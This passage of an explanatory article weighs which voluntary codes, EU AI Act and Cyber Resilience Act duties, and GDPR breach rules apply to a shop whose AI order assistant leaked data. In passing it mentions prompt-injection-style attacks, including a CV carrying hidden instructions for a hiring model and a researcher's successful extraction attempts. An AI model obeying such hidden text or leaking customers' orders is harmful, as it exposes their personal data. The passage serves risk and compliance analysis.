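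The code is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards organization, turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard doesn't bind companies by itself, but the shop can ask suppliers to follow it and write it into a contract. The shop should also name the company responsible for each control, since both companies count as developers.

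Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding but applies only to high-risk AI systems. It requires them to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their defences must address poisoning, altered inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The main duty falls on the provider, which can be a company that builds a system on a bought model and puts it into service under its own name. The provider and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

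These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An assistant that answers questions about orders isn't on the list, so Article 15 won't cover the shop's leak even then. It would cover a model that scores job applications, like the one in David C's example of a CV with hidden instructions.

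A separate part of the Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to give businesses building on them documentation about the models' capabilities and limitations. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025. It gives the shop a reason to ask what the supplier knows about hidden text, but it doesn't oblige the supplier to forward every new attack report.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that companies sell or otherwise supply in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users and send a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

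This reporting duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a researcher's demonstration doesn't trigger it. The reports from Guan, Mindgard and Permiso would not have been enough by themselves, even if they had arrived after the duty began. But if a malicious actor did exploit such a flaw in a product that the Act covers, the manufacturer couldn't avoid reporting it by calling it expected behaviour. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, regardless of whether the manufacturer intended it.

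| Text | Status in October 2026 | Does it cover the shop's assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Yes, for both the supplier and the shop |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract or other rule requires it | Yes, with similar roles |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | No, because the assistant isn't high-risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duty | In force since 11 September 2026 | No, while the shop uses the software only itself |

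If the shop sold its assistant as software for other shops to install, it would become a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act and would have to report any flaw that attackers exploit. A purely online service needs closer legal analysis, because the Act covers remote processing mainly where a product depends on it.

For now, data protection law covers the leak most clearly, and it applies whether or not a system uses AI. Under the EU and UK versions of the General Data Protection Regulation, the shop must protect its customers' personal data. It must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the researcher's six successful attempts exposed real customers' orders, the shop may already have a breach to report.

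This puts the duty on the company that can restrict the lookups, as Calabresi's principle recommends. But it gives the supplier much less reason to improve the model, so the shop has to seek improvements through its contract. It could ask for notice before the supplier changes the model, quick warnings about new attacks, and a named contact who must answer security reports within an agreed time. If the supplier refuses all three, the head of customer service should consider that before signing the next risk acceptance.
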